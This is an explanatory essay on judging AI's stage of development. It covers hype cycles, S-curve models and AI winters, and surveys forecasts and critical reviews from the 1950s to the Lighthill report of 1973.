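# How Mature Is AI? Expert Judgments of Its Stage of Development and the History of Its Hype Cycles

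## What it can mean to call a technology early or mature

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science in which researchers try to make machines do things people do by thinking, such as translating a letter or planning a route. It became a discipline in 1956, at a workshop at Dartmouth College in the United States. Researchers, officials and investors have argued ever since about how far along it is. Their judgments have influenced research budgets, laws and careers, and have often been wrong.

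Recent answers differ widely. In *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report for European policymakers with figures up to early 2025, CFG judged that AI could transform society within years rather than decades. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) described the artificial general intelligence that the industry promises as a "not-yet-existing technology" without a clear definition or proven feasibility.

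Someone could accept both of these judgments, because they concern different things. CFG's analysts assessed what existing systems could do, how quickly they were getting cheaper and how much money was going into them. Belsunces Gonçalves examined the goal of building a machine with the whole range of human intellect, and the people who promote it. AI can be early or mature on at least four separate scales.

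### The main terms

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, describe AI as a changing set of techniques and trace its ups and downs to two rival approaches. In symbolic AI, programs reason by applying hand-written rules to symbols. To filter junk e-mail, for example, a programmer would write down the signs of junk. In machine learning, programs improve from data. The programmer would instead collect thousands of messages that people have already sorted, and the program would learn from them which features indicate junk.

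A neural network is one kind of model that learns in this way. It consists of simple connected units, and training gradually adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network gives the right outputs for its examples. Deep learning, the technique behind the AI boom of the 2020s, is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, each of which processes the output of the previous one. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen call symbolic systems "white box" and neural systems "black box" because a person can read a symbolic system's rules, while a neural system's knowledge is stored in a mass of numbers.

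Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks. Definitions vary in strictness. Belsunces Gonçalves defines it strictly, as a system that can perform any intellectual function a human can.

### Four yardsticks

The most familiar measure of AI's maturity is its distance from human-level ability, but AI's abilities are very uneven. CFG's analysts noted that models had surpassed people at classifying images and at tests of English understanding, while some still failed to count the letter r in "strawberry". They argued that AI's strengths matter more than its weaknesses for its effect on society, since people can choose to use a system only where it is strong. That reasoning suits a forecast of economic impact but not an estimate of how near AGI is, because a general intelligence has to handle the tasks where AI is now weak too. Test scores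 are also an imperfect measure, because companies can tune a model to a particular test, and a good score on a tidy test may not carry over to messier work.

Depth of scientific understanding is a separate measure of maturity, based on whether anyone can explain why a method works and predict where it will fail. In *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, Chauvet (2018) collected the questions critics were then asking about deep learning, including whether its predictive skill transfers to unfamiliar situations and whether anyone can draw sound conclusions about cause and effect from it. A system may score very well even when its builders have no good answer to either question.

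A third way to judge a technology's stage is to ask how much more improvement its current methods will yield with more money, data and effort. Investors care about this measure most, but it is also the hardest to observe because it concerns results that nobody has obtained yet.

Finally, diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, households and institutions after its invention. The consulting firm Gartner (2026) reported in October 2026 that 17% of organizations had deployed AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and that more than 60% expected to do so within two years. By that measure, agents are at an early stage. Gartner also expects organizations to cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or weak risk controls. Chatbots had already spread much further by early 2025, when CFG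 put ChatGPT's weekly users at 400 million.

A technology can be far advanced by one of these measures and barely started by another. Steam engines were in wide commercial use, and had drained mines for more than a century, before Sadi Carnot's work of 1824 began to explain what limited their efficiency. By contrast, physicists have understood the basic reactions of nuclear fusion since the 1930s, but no commercial power station runs on them. It is therefore unclear what someone means by calling AI "still early" unless they specify the measure.

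### The S-curve and its ceiling

Most talk of early and mature technologies relies on the S-curve, in which growth is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as it nears a limit. In the usual explanation for technical performance, given by Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, early investment brings small gains because people understand little, progress speeds up as knowledge accumulates, and performance levels off at the technology's inherent limits. The S-curve is also used to describe adoption. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, trace that use to the early 1960s, when Everett Rogers divided the people who take up a new product into groups running from innovators to laggards. The two uses are easy to confuse, but the performance curve shows how much a method can still improve, while the adoption curve shows how widely it has spread.

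The standard formula for an S-curve is the logistic function. For a quantity N that starts at 1, it is

N(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−rt))

where t is time, K is the ceiling and r sets the speed of growth. At any moment N grows at the rate r(1 − N/K). While N is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is almost the same as pure exponential growth, e^(rt). As N approaches K the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops.

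Suppose two technologies both start at 1 with the same r, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. Their initial growth rates are 0.99r and 0.999r, which are practically equal. When pure exponential growth would have reached 10, the first is at 100 / (1 + 99/10), or about 9.2, and the second is at 1,000 / (1 + 999/10), or about 9.9.

| Pure exponential growth | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
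|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 500 |

Early data give very little information about where a technology's limit lies. In the first row the gap between the two technologies is about 8%, which ordinary measurement error could hide. An observer who did not already know r would find it even harder to tell them apart, because a growth rate about 3% lower would explain the whole gap. Yet the first technology has already used 9% of its potential and the second only 1%. By the second row the two are easy to tell apart, but the first is already halfway to its limit.

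A ceiling ten times higher also adds surprisingly little time to the period of rapid growth. If both quantities double every year at the start, the first reaches its halfway point after about 6.6 years and the second after about 10, a little over three years later.

A new method can also begin a fresh curve just as an old one flattens. CFG's analysts thought something like this was happening in AI, with new approaches getting past apparent limits to scaling, the practice of improving models by adding computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If so, a slowdown in one method is poor evidence about the field as a whole. Adoption is easier to place on its curve because the number of organizations sets a ceiling that is roughly known, and 17% can be measured against it. Nobody knows the ceiling for what an AI method will eventually be able to do.

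### Gartner's hype cycle

In 1995 Gartner introduced the hype cycle, which tracks what people believe about a technology as it develops, something the S-curve leaves out. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen explain the hype cycle as the sum of two curves. One is a bell-shaped curve of expectations, which rises quickly through excitement and imitation and falls when real limitations appear. The other is the S-curve of maturity, which rises slowly beneath it. Their sum has a steep peak, a dip and then a gentle climb to a steady level.

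Gartner divides the hype cycle into five phases. The Innovation Trigger is an event, such as a breakthrough or a product launch, that gets people talking. At the Peak of Inflated Expectations, more people use the product, but there is still more hype than proof. In the Trough of Disillusionment, the excitement wears off and early adopters report poor performance and low returns. The Slope of Enlightenment begins when early adopters see some benefit and others learn how to fit the technology to their organizations. On the Plateau of Productivity, the technology goes mainstream. Gartner publishes charts that place dozens of technologies along this cycle. Its *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024) put generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, just past the peak.

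Researchers have questioned these charts, which Gartner offers to clients as an "objective map" that will keep them from adopting a technology too early or giving up on it too soon. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, reviewed Gartner's energy and utilities reports from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For three of them (tidal power, photovoltaic generation and a way of turning coal into gas before burning it), they compared Gartner's placements with counts of news articles and internet searches. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize" the method and urged Gartner to base it on a mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found results that did not match the firm's reports.

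A 2024 *Free exchange* column in The Economist extended a count that the investor Michael Mullany had made in 2016, again using Gartner's placements. By this rough count, perhaps a fifth of technologies went from excitement to despondency to wide adoption. Many others spread without these swings, and about six in ten of those that fell into the trough never came out. The last figure is evidence against treating disappointment as a sign that recovery is coming.

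There is still evidence that hype occurs. Shi and Herniman cite a study by Alkemade and Suurs that examined several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008 and found signs of hype and disappointment in all three technologies it followed. But the shape of hype differs between technologies. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) examined internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity and found that the patterns "vary a lot". Gartner has never settled what the vertical axis of its chart measures. Shi and Herniman point out that it sometimes stands for expectation and sometimes for visibility, though a scandal can make a technology more visible without raising expectations. There is also no firm account of how the hype curve and the S-curve line up in time, so a firm cannot use the chart to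 decide when to invest.

With AI, it is also hard to decide what is going through the hype cycle. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen treat the field's history as many overlapping cycles, one for each technique, and some techniques have gone through more than one. In 1996 the computer scientist Hyacinth Nwana warned that companies that did not invest in software agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later Nwana and a co-author wrote that such expectations had been too high. In December 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted that agents would take over the logic of business software. As Pitkäranta and Hyvönen say, the earlier disappointment does not show that Nadella was wrong, because the surrounding technology had changed a great deal in the meantime.

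### How promises change what they describe

Gartner's chart treats expectations as something that happens to a technology. Since the 1990s, a group of European scholars in a field called the sociology of expectations has argued that expectations also help make the technology. Van Lente's thesis, *Promising technology* (1993), follows promises at three scales: a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology and the worldwide race to build high-definition television. Its central claim is that promises turn into requirements. Once enough people accept that something is possible, those who promised it come under pressure to deliver.

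In *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, Borup and Konrad (2004) describe a technological promise as starting with a vague picture of a possible world. The people who take it up ask for more specific functions, and these requirements define a protected space, which in practice means some funding and a research project. The work there leads to new promises and new requirements. After several rounds, the gap between the promise and the technology may narrow. Expectations can also collapse suddenly and lose their power to coordinate people, and may later return in the same form or a different one.

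Borup, Brown and colleagues drew this work together in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006). As Barkett summarises their argument in *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. Expectations also win allies and help in "building mutually binding obligations and agendas", in the words of a founding article quoted in Making Science Public's *Promises, promises, promises* (2017).

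Barkett applies these ideas to two essays from the autumn of 2024, one by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and one by Dario Amodei, the head of its competitor Anthropic. Although the essays differ greatly in length and tone, Barkett finds that both present AGI as the next step in history and the writer's own company as indispensable to it. Barkett concedes that a close reading of two texts cannot establish whether investors or officials believed them. Belsunces Gonçalves makes a stronger claim, that AGI is a case of "deep hype". Its promises concern a future so distant and undefined that nobody can check them now, so the disappointment that ends ordinary hype never has to arrive. The weak point in that argument is that AI companies also sell things now. CFG's analysts cite about $10 billion of AI revenue at Microsoft in 2024 and a projected $3.7 billion at OpenAI. But they add that OpenAI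 was spending more than it took in, and by some estimates would continue to do so until 2029, so a good deal still depends on expectations.

If this sociology is even partly right, judgments of AI's stage can affect its progress. Investors who believe that AI is early and has much room to improve pay for computers and researchers, and the progress that follows seems to prove them right. Funders who believe that a method has reached its limit withdraw, and the method then stalls for lack of work. The logistic formula helps show the limit of this effect. Money and enthusiasm can raise r, the growth rate, but they cannot raise K, the ceiling of a given method. They can, however, support the search for another method with a higher ceiling.

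### AI winters

An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and belief in it fall sharply after a boom, usually because the field has not met expectations. Most histories place one in the 1970s and another after the boom of the 1980s. Chauvet counts waves of philosophical criticism instead of funding and infers a thirty-year cycle, with turns near 1958, 1988 and 2018. Three turns are too few to establish a regular period.

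Some definitions, including Pitkäranta and Hyvönen's own, add that research progress slows in a winter. Their evidence gives some reason to leave progress out of the definition. They gathered the published charts of AI's ups and downs that they could find, from sixteen sources, and rescaled each to run from −10 at its lowest point to +10 at its highest. The charts generally show the years from 1995 to 2010 as a winter. Yet between 2000 and 2010 research boomed on the Semantic Web, a plan to label the contents of the World Wide Web so that programs could reason about them. The Semantic Web drew directly on symbolic AI, but none of the charts includes it. This comparison measures how later authors drew the history and contains no funding figures, so it is evidence about AI's reputation in those years more than about its budgets.

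## 1956–1972: founders who expected human-level machines within a generation

AI's first boom followed the Dartmouth workshop. Over the next fifteen years, several of the field's most prominent researchers predicted that machines would match human thought within a few decades, and sometimes much sooner. Later writers often cite these forecasts as proof that AI researchers always overpromise, but they do not always look closely at what the forecasters claimed.

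### The predictions and their scope

Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology made the most precise forecasts. On November 14, 1957 Simon gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh to the Operations Research Society of America, written jointly with Allen Newell and published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later opened an attack on the field, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), by quoting its four predictions for the next ten years:

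- A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs.

Simon also said that machines would come to handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but gave no date beyond "a visible future". When the ten years ran out in 1967, no computer was close to winning the chess championship. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the prediction. Psychologists also took longer than Simon expected. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, they widely accepted the idea of the mind as a computer only after personal computers reached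 their laboratories in the late 1970s.

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early predictions to their original texts and noted that Simon went on to say people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

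The context softens Simon's forecast about jobs but does little to soften his technical claim. A worker can have a comparative advantage in a task even if a machine does it better, as long as the machine's lead is greater in other tasks. In another passage from 1960, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, Simon wrote that the technical ability to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations" was "much less than 25 years" away.

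The mathematician I. J. Good expected machines to go well beyond people, because a good enough machine could design a better one. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 Good's estimate was 1978, at a cost of 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or roughly $50 million to $5 billion. Good's 1965 article defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" and called its arrival in the twentieth century more probable than not. By 1970 Good's date was about 1994, give or take ten years. The central estimate was 20 years away in 1959, 16 in 1962 and 24 in 1970, so the expected date was no closer after a decade.

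Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was less exact about dates. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved", with few parts of intellect left beyond machines. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline for his 1967 prediction fell in the 1990s.

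The attribution of a far bolder prediction to Minsky is doubtful. In a November 1970 Life magazine article about Shakey, a wheeled robot in California, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal and, in a later interview, called the quotation made up. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that Darrach described demonstrations the Shakey team never gave.

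Muehlhauser also lists errors that anyone can check. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that a machine that could barely get down a straight corridor could travel about the moon for months. These errors don't prove that Minsky never said the words, but they make the quotation poor evidence of what he believed. The 1967 forecast, which he published himself, is much better evidence. An article in The Conversation about present-day chatbots nevertheless repeats the Life prediction as fact.

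### Why human-level machines seemed close

By the time of the 1957 speech, Simon and Newell had built the Logic Theorist with the programmer Clifford Shaw. The program, which Simon and Newell described in a June 1956 report, proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. Most people thought proving such theorems required a mind.

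The Logic Theorist started with five axioms and worked backwards from the statement it had to prove:

1. It looked for an axiom or proved theorem that would become the target once it substituted other expressions for the letters.
2. If it found none, it looked for a known statement of the form "A implies the target" and tried to prove A instead.
3. If the target had the form "P implies R", it could look for a known theorem "P implies Q" and then try to prove "Q implies R".

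Each attempt could produce further problems to solve, and trying everything would have taken too long. The program therefore used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose promising steps. For example, it compared an expression with the goal and favoured steps that reduced the difference.

One of the program's simplest proofs needed only substitution. To prove (p → ¬p) → ¬p, or "if p implies not-p, then not-p", the program took the axiom (A ∨ A) → A, or "if A or A, then A", and replaced A with ¬p to get (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p. *Principia* defines "X implies Y" as "not-X or Y", so the program could rewrite ¬p ∨ ¬p as p → ¬p, which completed the proof.

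The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, it found a new and better proof of one of them, theorem 2.85. Newell and Simon submitted a paper to the Journal of Symbolic Logic with the program listed as a co-author, but the journal rejected it. Dreyfus pointed out that a program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without heuristics. A mechanical procedure can prove theorems of this kind, so proving them was weaker evidence about thought than it looked and showed little about problems that have no known procedure.

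Newell, Shaw and Simon thought the Logic Theorist had also taught them something about people. Their *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958) set out a theory of how humans solve problems and used the program as an experimental subject. When the mathematician Richard Bellman complained that it was "irresponsible" to talk of machines that think, learn and create without defining the words, Simon and Newell replied that they meant exactly what people mean when they apply those words to humans. If thinking was heuristic search, and a machine already did some of it, most of the remaining work might be writing more programs.

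Chess seemed to offer a direct test of this idea. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, which Claude Shannon first presented in 1949, argued that because people generally believe good chess requires thinking, a machine that played well would force them either to accept mechanized thought or to narrow their idea of thinking. Two historians later recalled that many young researchers went further and believed chess would reveal principles behind all intelligent behavior. The historians also noted an obvious objection, that some brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and some brilliant people play chess badly. Deep Blue eventually confirmed the objection, since it could beat the world champion but do nothing else.

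In 1961 Minsky said that an existing computer, the IBM 704, might match people in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, though he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone does arithmetic about 2.9 million times faster than that machine. Researchers also had a financial reason for confidence. According to Communications of the ACM, early AI laboratories relied on a few wealthy sponsors, mainly military ones, and researchers had to persuade them that spectacular success was near.

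### The perceptron and its limits

While Newell and Simon programmed computers to manipulate symbols, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built machines loosely modeled on the brain. Dreyfus and Dreyfus's *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* is named for these rival approaches. Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, an early neural network, had a crude 400-pixel camera, a layer of 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. Each output multiplied the signals reaching it by their weights, added the results, and switched on if the total passed a threshold. When the machine gave a wrong answer in training, it strengthened or weakened the weights responsible.

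In 1958 The New York Times reported that the US Navy, which funded work on the perceptron, said it would lead to machines able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The perceptron sorted simple images, which was no evidence that it would lead to most of these abilities.

A short proof shows how little a single layer of weights can do. Take one output with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and θ is the threshold, and otherwise it is 0. The function "exclusive or" should give 1 when exactly one input is 1. That requires four inequalities:

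| x₁ | x₂ | Correct output | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding w₁ > θ to w₂ > θ gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Because θ is zero or more, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. The last row requires the opposite, so no choice of weights works, however long the machine trains.

Minsky and Seymour Papert, also at MIT, proved much more general results in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They considered machines with fixed detectors between the picture and the adjustable weights. Such a machine could not determine whether the number of black dots was odd or even unless at least one detector covered the whole picture. If each detector covered only a small patch, the machine could not determine whether a figure was in one piece.

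These theorems apply only to networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Additional layers remove the limits, though researchers did not yet have a good way to train them. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would be fruitless, but they did not prove it, and later work showed they were wrong. A standard textbook quoted by Muehlhauser nevertheless blames their book for the near-disappearance of funding for neural networks.

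### Dreyfus and the road to the moon

Dreyfus came to the subject through his brother Stuart, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organization set up to support the US Air Force. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Dreyfus to evaluate the AI work of Newell and Simon. Dreyfus accepted that early programs had succeeded at some tasks but denied that this showed progress toward intelligence.

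In his report, Dreyfus described a recurring pattern of quick success on easy cases followed by diminishing returns. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years, and computers still could not choose the right meaning of a word from its context. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Two of the field's supporters had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". By that definition, Dreyfus wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. Climbing does bring the man closer to the moon, but the method has a limit, as growth along an S-curve does.

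Dreyfus thought AI was close to its limit because people do not think only by searching. A good chess player first notices that part of the board looks promising ("zeroing in") and only then works through the possible moves ("counting out"). Programs could only count out, and in chess the possibilities multiply too fast. Dreyfus argued that people also tolerate ambiguity and pick out what is essential in a problem, while a digital computer needs everything made explicit. He therefore expected computers to do well at checkers and simple logic, but thought significant progress in chess or ordinary language would require an entirely different kind of computer.

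Newell and Simon criticized the report vigorously, and Papert wrote a long, angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Papert argued that the apparent stagnation was a sign of maturity. He compared AI to aviation, whose pioneers built whole airplanes, while the engineers who later worked on supersonic airliners each solved specialized problems. An outsider who judged those engineers only by finished aircraft would see no progress.

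Papert also accused Dreyfus of ignoring quantity. If a chess position allows about 30 legal moves and a checkers position about 7, looking six moves ahead (counting both players' moves) means examining 729 million sequences in chess and about 118,000 in checkers. The difference is large but one of degree, and a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might overcome it. Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade.

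Papert also challenged Dreyfus's written claim that no chess program could play even amateur chess. He arranged a game between Dreyfus and a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing existing programs, not making a prediction. Papert replied that if Greenblatt's program counted as significant progress, Dreyfus's way of locating the limits of computers was unreliable.

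Papert turned out to be right about chess. Deep Blue won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions on fast hardware. But Dreyfus was right about much else. Muehlhauser, who had expected to find Dreyfus's report weak, concluded that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus's main error was to blame the digital computer for the limits of hand-written rules. The systems that eventually translated well and recognized objects in photographs ran on digital computers but learned from examples.

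### How widely researchers shared the optimism

Several respected people doubted the short timetables without rejecting AI. Shannon suggested in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer, and in 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". At the 1961 discussion where Minsky talked about the IBM 704, he offered to bet that the machine could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, and John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked, "how long do we have to wait?" Even the business press could be cautious. The year after Simon's speech, Fortune (1958) wrote only that a computer might "someday" discover and prove a new theorem.

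Most early AI papers gave no date for human-level machines, so the famous quotations overrepresent people confident enough to give one. Only five of the 65 published forecasts Muehlhauser examined came from the earliest AI scientists before 1971. He guesses that a newcomer who spent less than 15 hours on the subject, mostly with optimists, might well have believed them, while 40 hours of serious study would probably have led to views closer to Shannon's. But he admits that nobody can now read the old arguments without knowing what happened next.

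The earliest known survey dates from 1972, when 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI predicted when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. Of these, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later (percentages are rounded). The results appeared in 1973, the year of the Lighthill report, a critical British review of the field.

About 18 of the 67 therefore still had hopes similar to Minsky's, and their deadline of 1992 passed without such a machine. The median answer was between 1992 and 2022. The survey does not appear to have measured respondents' confidence. Without an earlier survey for comparison, it is impossible to tell whether researchers had become more cautious since 1960 or whether most had never been as optimistic as Simon and Minsky.

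## 1966–1980: critical reports, funding cuts and the disputed first AI winter

Most of the computer scientists surveyed in 1972 still expected human-level machines within fifty years. By then the American and British agencies that paid for AI research had begun commissioning reviews of it. Many histories trace a first AI winter to two of these reviews, one of machine translation in 1966 and one of AI as a whole in 1973.

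### The ALPAC report on machine translation

For about a decade, the US Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation paid researchers to make computers translate foreign texts, mainly Russian science. In 1964, at the agencies' request, the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise them. Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Labs, who in 1961 had pressed Minsky to name a date. Hutchins recounts in *ALPAC* (1996) that two members were former machine-translation researchers who had lost faith in the work.

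ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as producing useful text by algorithm, with no human translating or editing. By that standard, the committee said, nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text, and "none is in immediate prospect". Part of its evidence was a 1965 test by the American Institutes for Research, which compared how well readers did with three English versions of Russian documents: a human translation, the raw output of the US Air Force's system, and the same output after a person had corrected it. The table shows how much worse readers did with the machine versions than with the human one.

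| | Physics, raw | Physics, corrected | Earth sciences, raw | Earth sciences, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | 10% | 3% | 16% | 5% |
| Slower | 21% | 11% | 21% | 11% |
| Lower comprehension | 29% | 13% | 25% | 23% |

Raw machine translations conveyed much of the meaning, but they were slow to read and could mislead. In one sample, the Air Force system turned "cells of different tissues" into "cages of different fabrics", because Russian uses one word for "cell" and "cage" and another for "tissue" and "fabric". The committee remarked that the output of a 1954 demonstration was easier to read than anything produced ten years later. Hutchins considers this comparison unfair, since the 1954 system handled only a restricted set of sentences, while the later ones translated unprepared scientific articles. But the contrast supported the committee's warning that early results on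 selected text had been "deceptively encouraging".

Much of the case against machine translation was economic. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for corrected machine output, compared with $33 for outside translators, and its documents took 109 days on average. There was also no shortage of translators, as one government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. These findings described one market at 1960s prices, and Hutchins faults the committee for ignoring the needs of business and of other languages.

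ALPAC put government spending on machine translation and closely related subjects at $20 million over ten years. Hutchins found that this total included conferences, foreign work and probably a good deal of computer equipment. He estimated that American machine translation research received closer to $12–13 million. The committee wanted future money to go to aids for human translators and to basic research on language. In a statement issued with the report, Pierce proposed $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. That was more per year than the agencies had been spending on machine translation, even by ALPAC's count.

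US government funding for translation projects declined more gradually than a textbook quoted by Muehlhauser suggests, which says that the government canceled all of it after the ALPAC report. According to Hutchins, projects at three universities had ended by 1964, and Georgetown's, the best known, had received no funding after 1963. Nelson (1967), reporting on ALPAC in the journal Science, still named projects at Texas, Georgetown and the CIA, and the Texas group continued until 1975. Hutchins nevertheless blames the report for ending substantial American funding for about twenty years and for persuading other scientists that machine translation was hopeless.

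### Lighthill's case against a general science of AI

In Britain, the Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and the group at Edinburgh also wanted an expensive American computer. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill to survey the field. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids and had no background in AI. He spent about two months on the survey, which the council published with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

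Lighthill sorted AI research by its purpose. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading printed characters or working out the structure of a chemical. Category C used computers to model the brain and nervous system, so that scientists could compare the models with data from biology and psychology. Category B, "building robots", was meant to bridge the two. It covered machines and programs that imitated human skills without doing useful work, such as programs that played chess or moved blocks around a simulated table.

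He found respectable, if disappointing, results in automation and in the study of the nervous system, but judged that robot building had failed to connect the two. He therefore saw no reason to treat AI as a single field. He predicted that it would split up over the next 25 years, with the successful parts joining the subjects they served.

His main technical explanation for the disappointments was the combinatorial explosion, which Dreyfus had already stressed in chess. A program with n options at each of r steps faces n^r possible sequences. With 30 options and 10 steps, that is about 5.9 × 10^14, and a computer checking a million sequences a second would need roughly 19 years. Faster hardware alone helps very little. A computer a thousand times faster would finish in a week, but it would need about 17 years if the problem grew by just two steps.

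Cutting the number of options helps far more. If a rule of thumb leaves only 5 options worth trying at each step, ten steps give about 9.8 million sequences, which the slower computer could check in 10 seconds. Lighthill accepted that such heuristics worked but pointed out that they came from people. He wrote that chess programs combined the programmer's intelligence with the computer's speed. Programs succeeded when programmers had built in detailed knowledge of one subject, and he saw no prospect of a general program that could gather such knowledge itself.

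Lighthill applied the same reasoning to the most admired program of the day, written by Terry Winograd at MIT, which held typed conversations about blocks on a table. He praised it highly, but the program needed a large computer and still conversed slowly, even about such a small world. He expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending the method to a much wider one.

### The replies

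The psychologist Stuart Sutherland, whose reply appeared with the report, wanted the letter B to stand for basic research. He argued that this research aimed to find the general principles of intelligent behavior and had produced most of the ideas and programming languages used in the other two categories. But he conceded that Britain had little first-class basic work and that much of it was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill and called "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label".

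Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group and had the most to lose, complained that Lighthill had read the work of the leading American researchers without asking for their opinions. He also compared experimental robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of airflow. He argued that aerodynamics, rather than the wind tunnel, is the bridge between aircraft design and the study of birds. Michie wanted an equivalent theory of intelligence, though he admitted that it was still at a primitive stage.

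John McCarthy, at Stanford, made a similar objection in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974). He wrote that Lighthill's categories had no place for AI's main scientific activity, the study of information and problem solving independently of both applications and brains. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had developed heuristics to reduce it. He thought the hard part was finding ways to represent knowledge in a program, and that researchers would have to make progress on this before machines could acquire knowledge for themselves. He also criticized his own field for publishing too many papers that announced a computer had done something new without explaining how, and he judged AI "only moderately successful" so far.

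The combinatorial explosion rules out blind search, but it does not show that people must always supply the heuristics. Go programs of the 2010s learned from games which moves were worth examining. Lighthill was more accurate about timing. He reported a general view among students of the subject that no broad learning system with a large store of knowledge would appear in the twentieth century, and none did. He was too pessimistic about some narrow tasks, such as machine reading of handwritten characters, which he thought was "completely out of reach". American banks were using neural networks to read handwritten checks in the 1990s.

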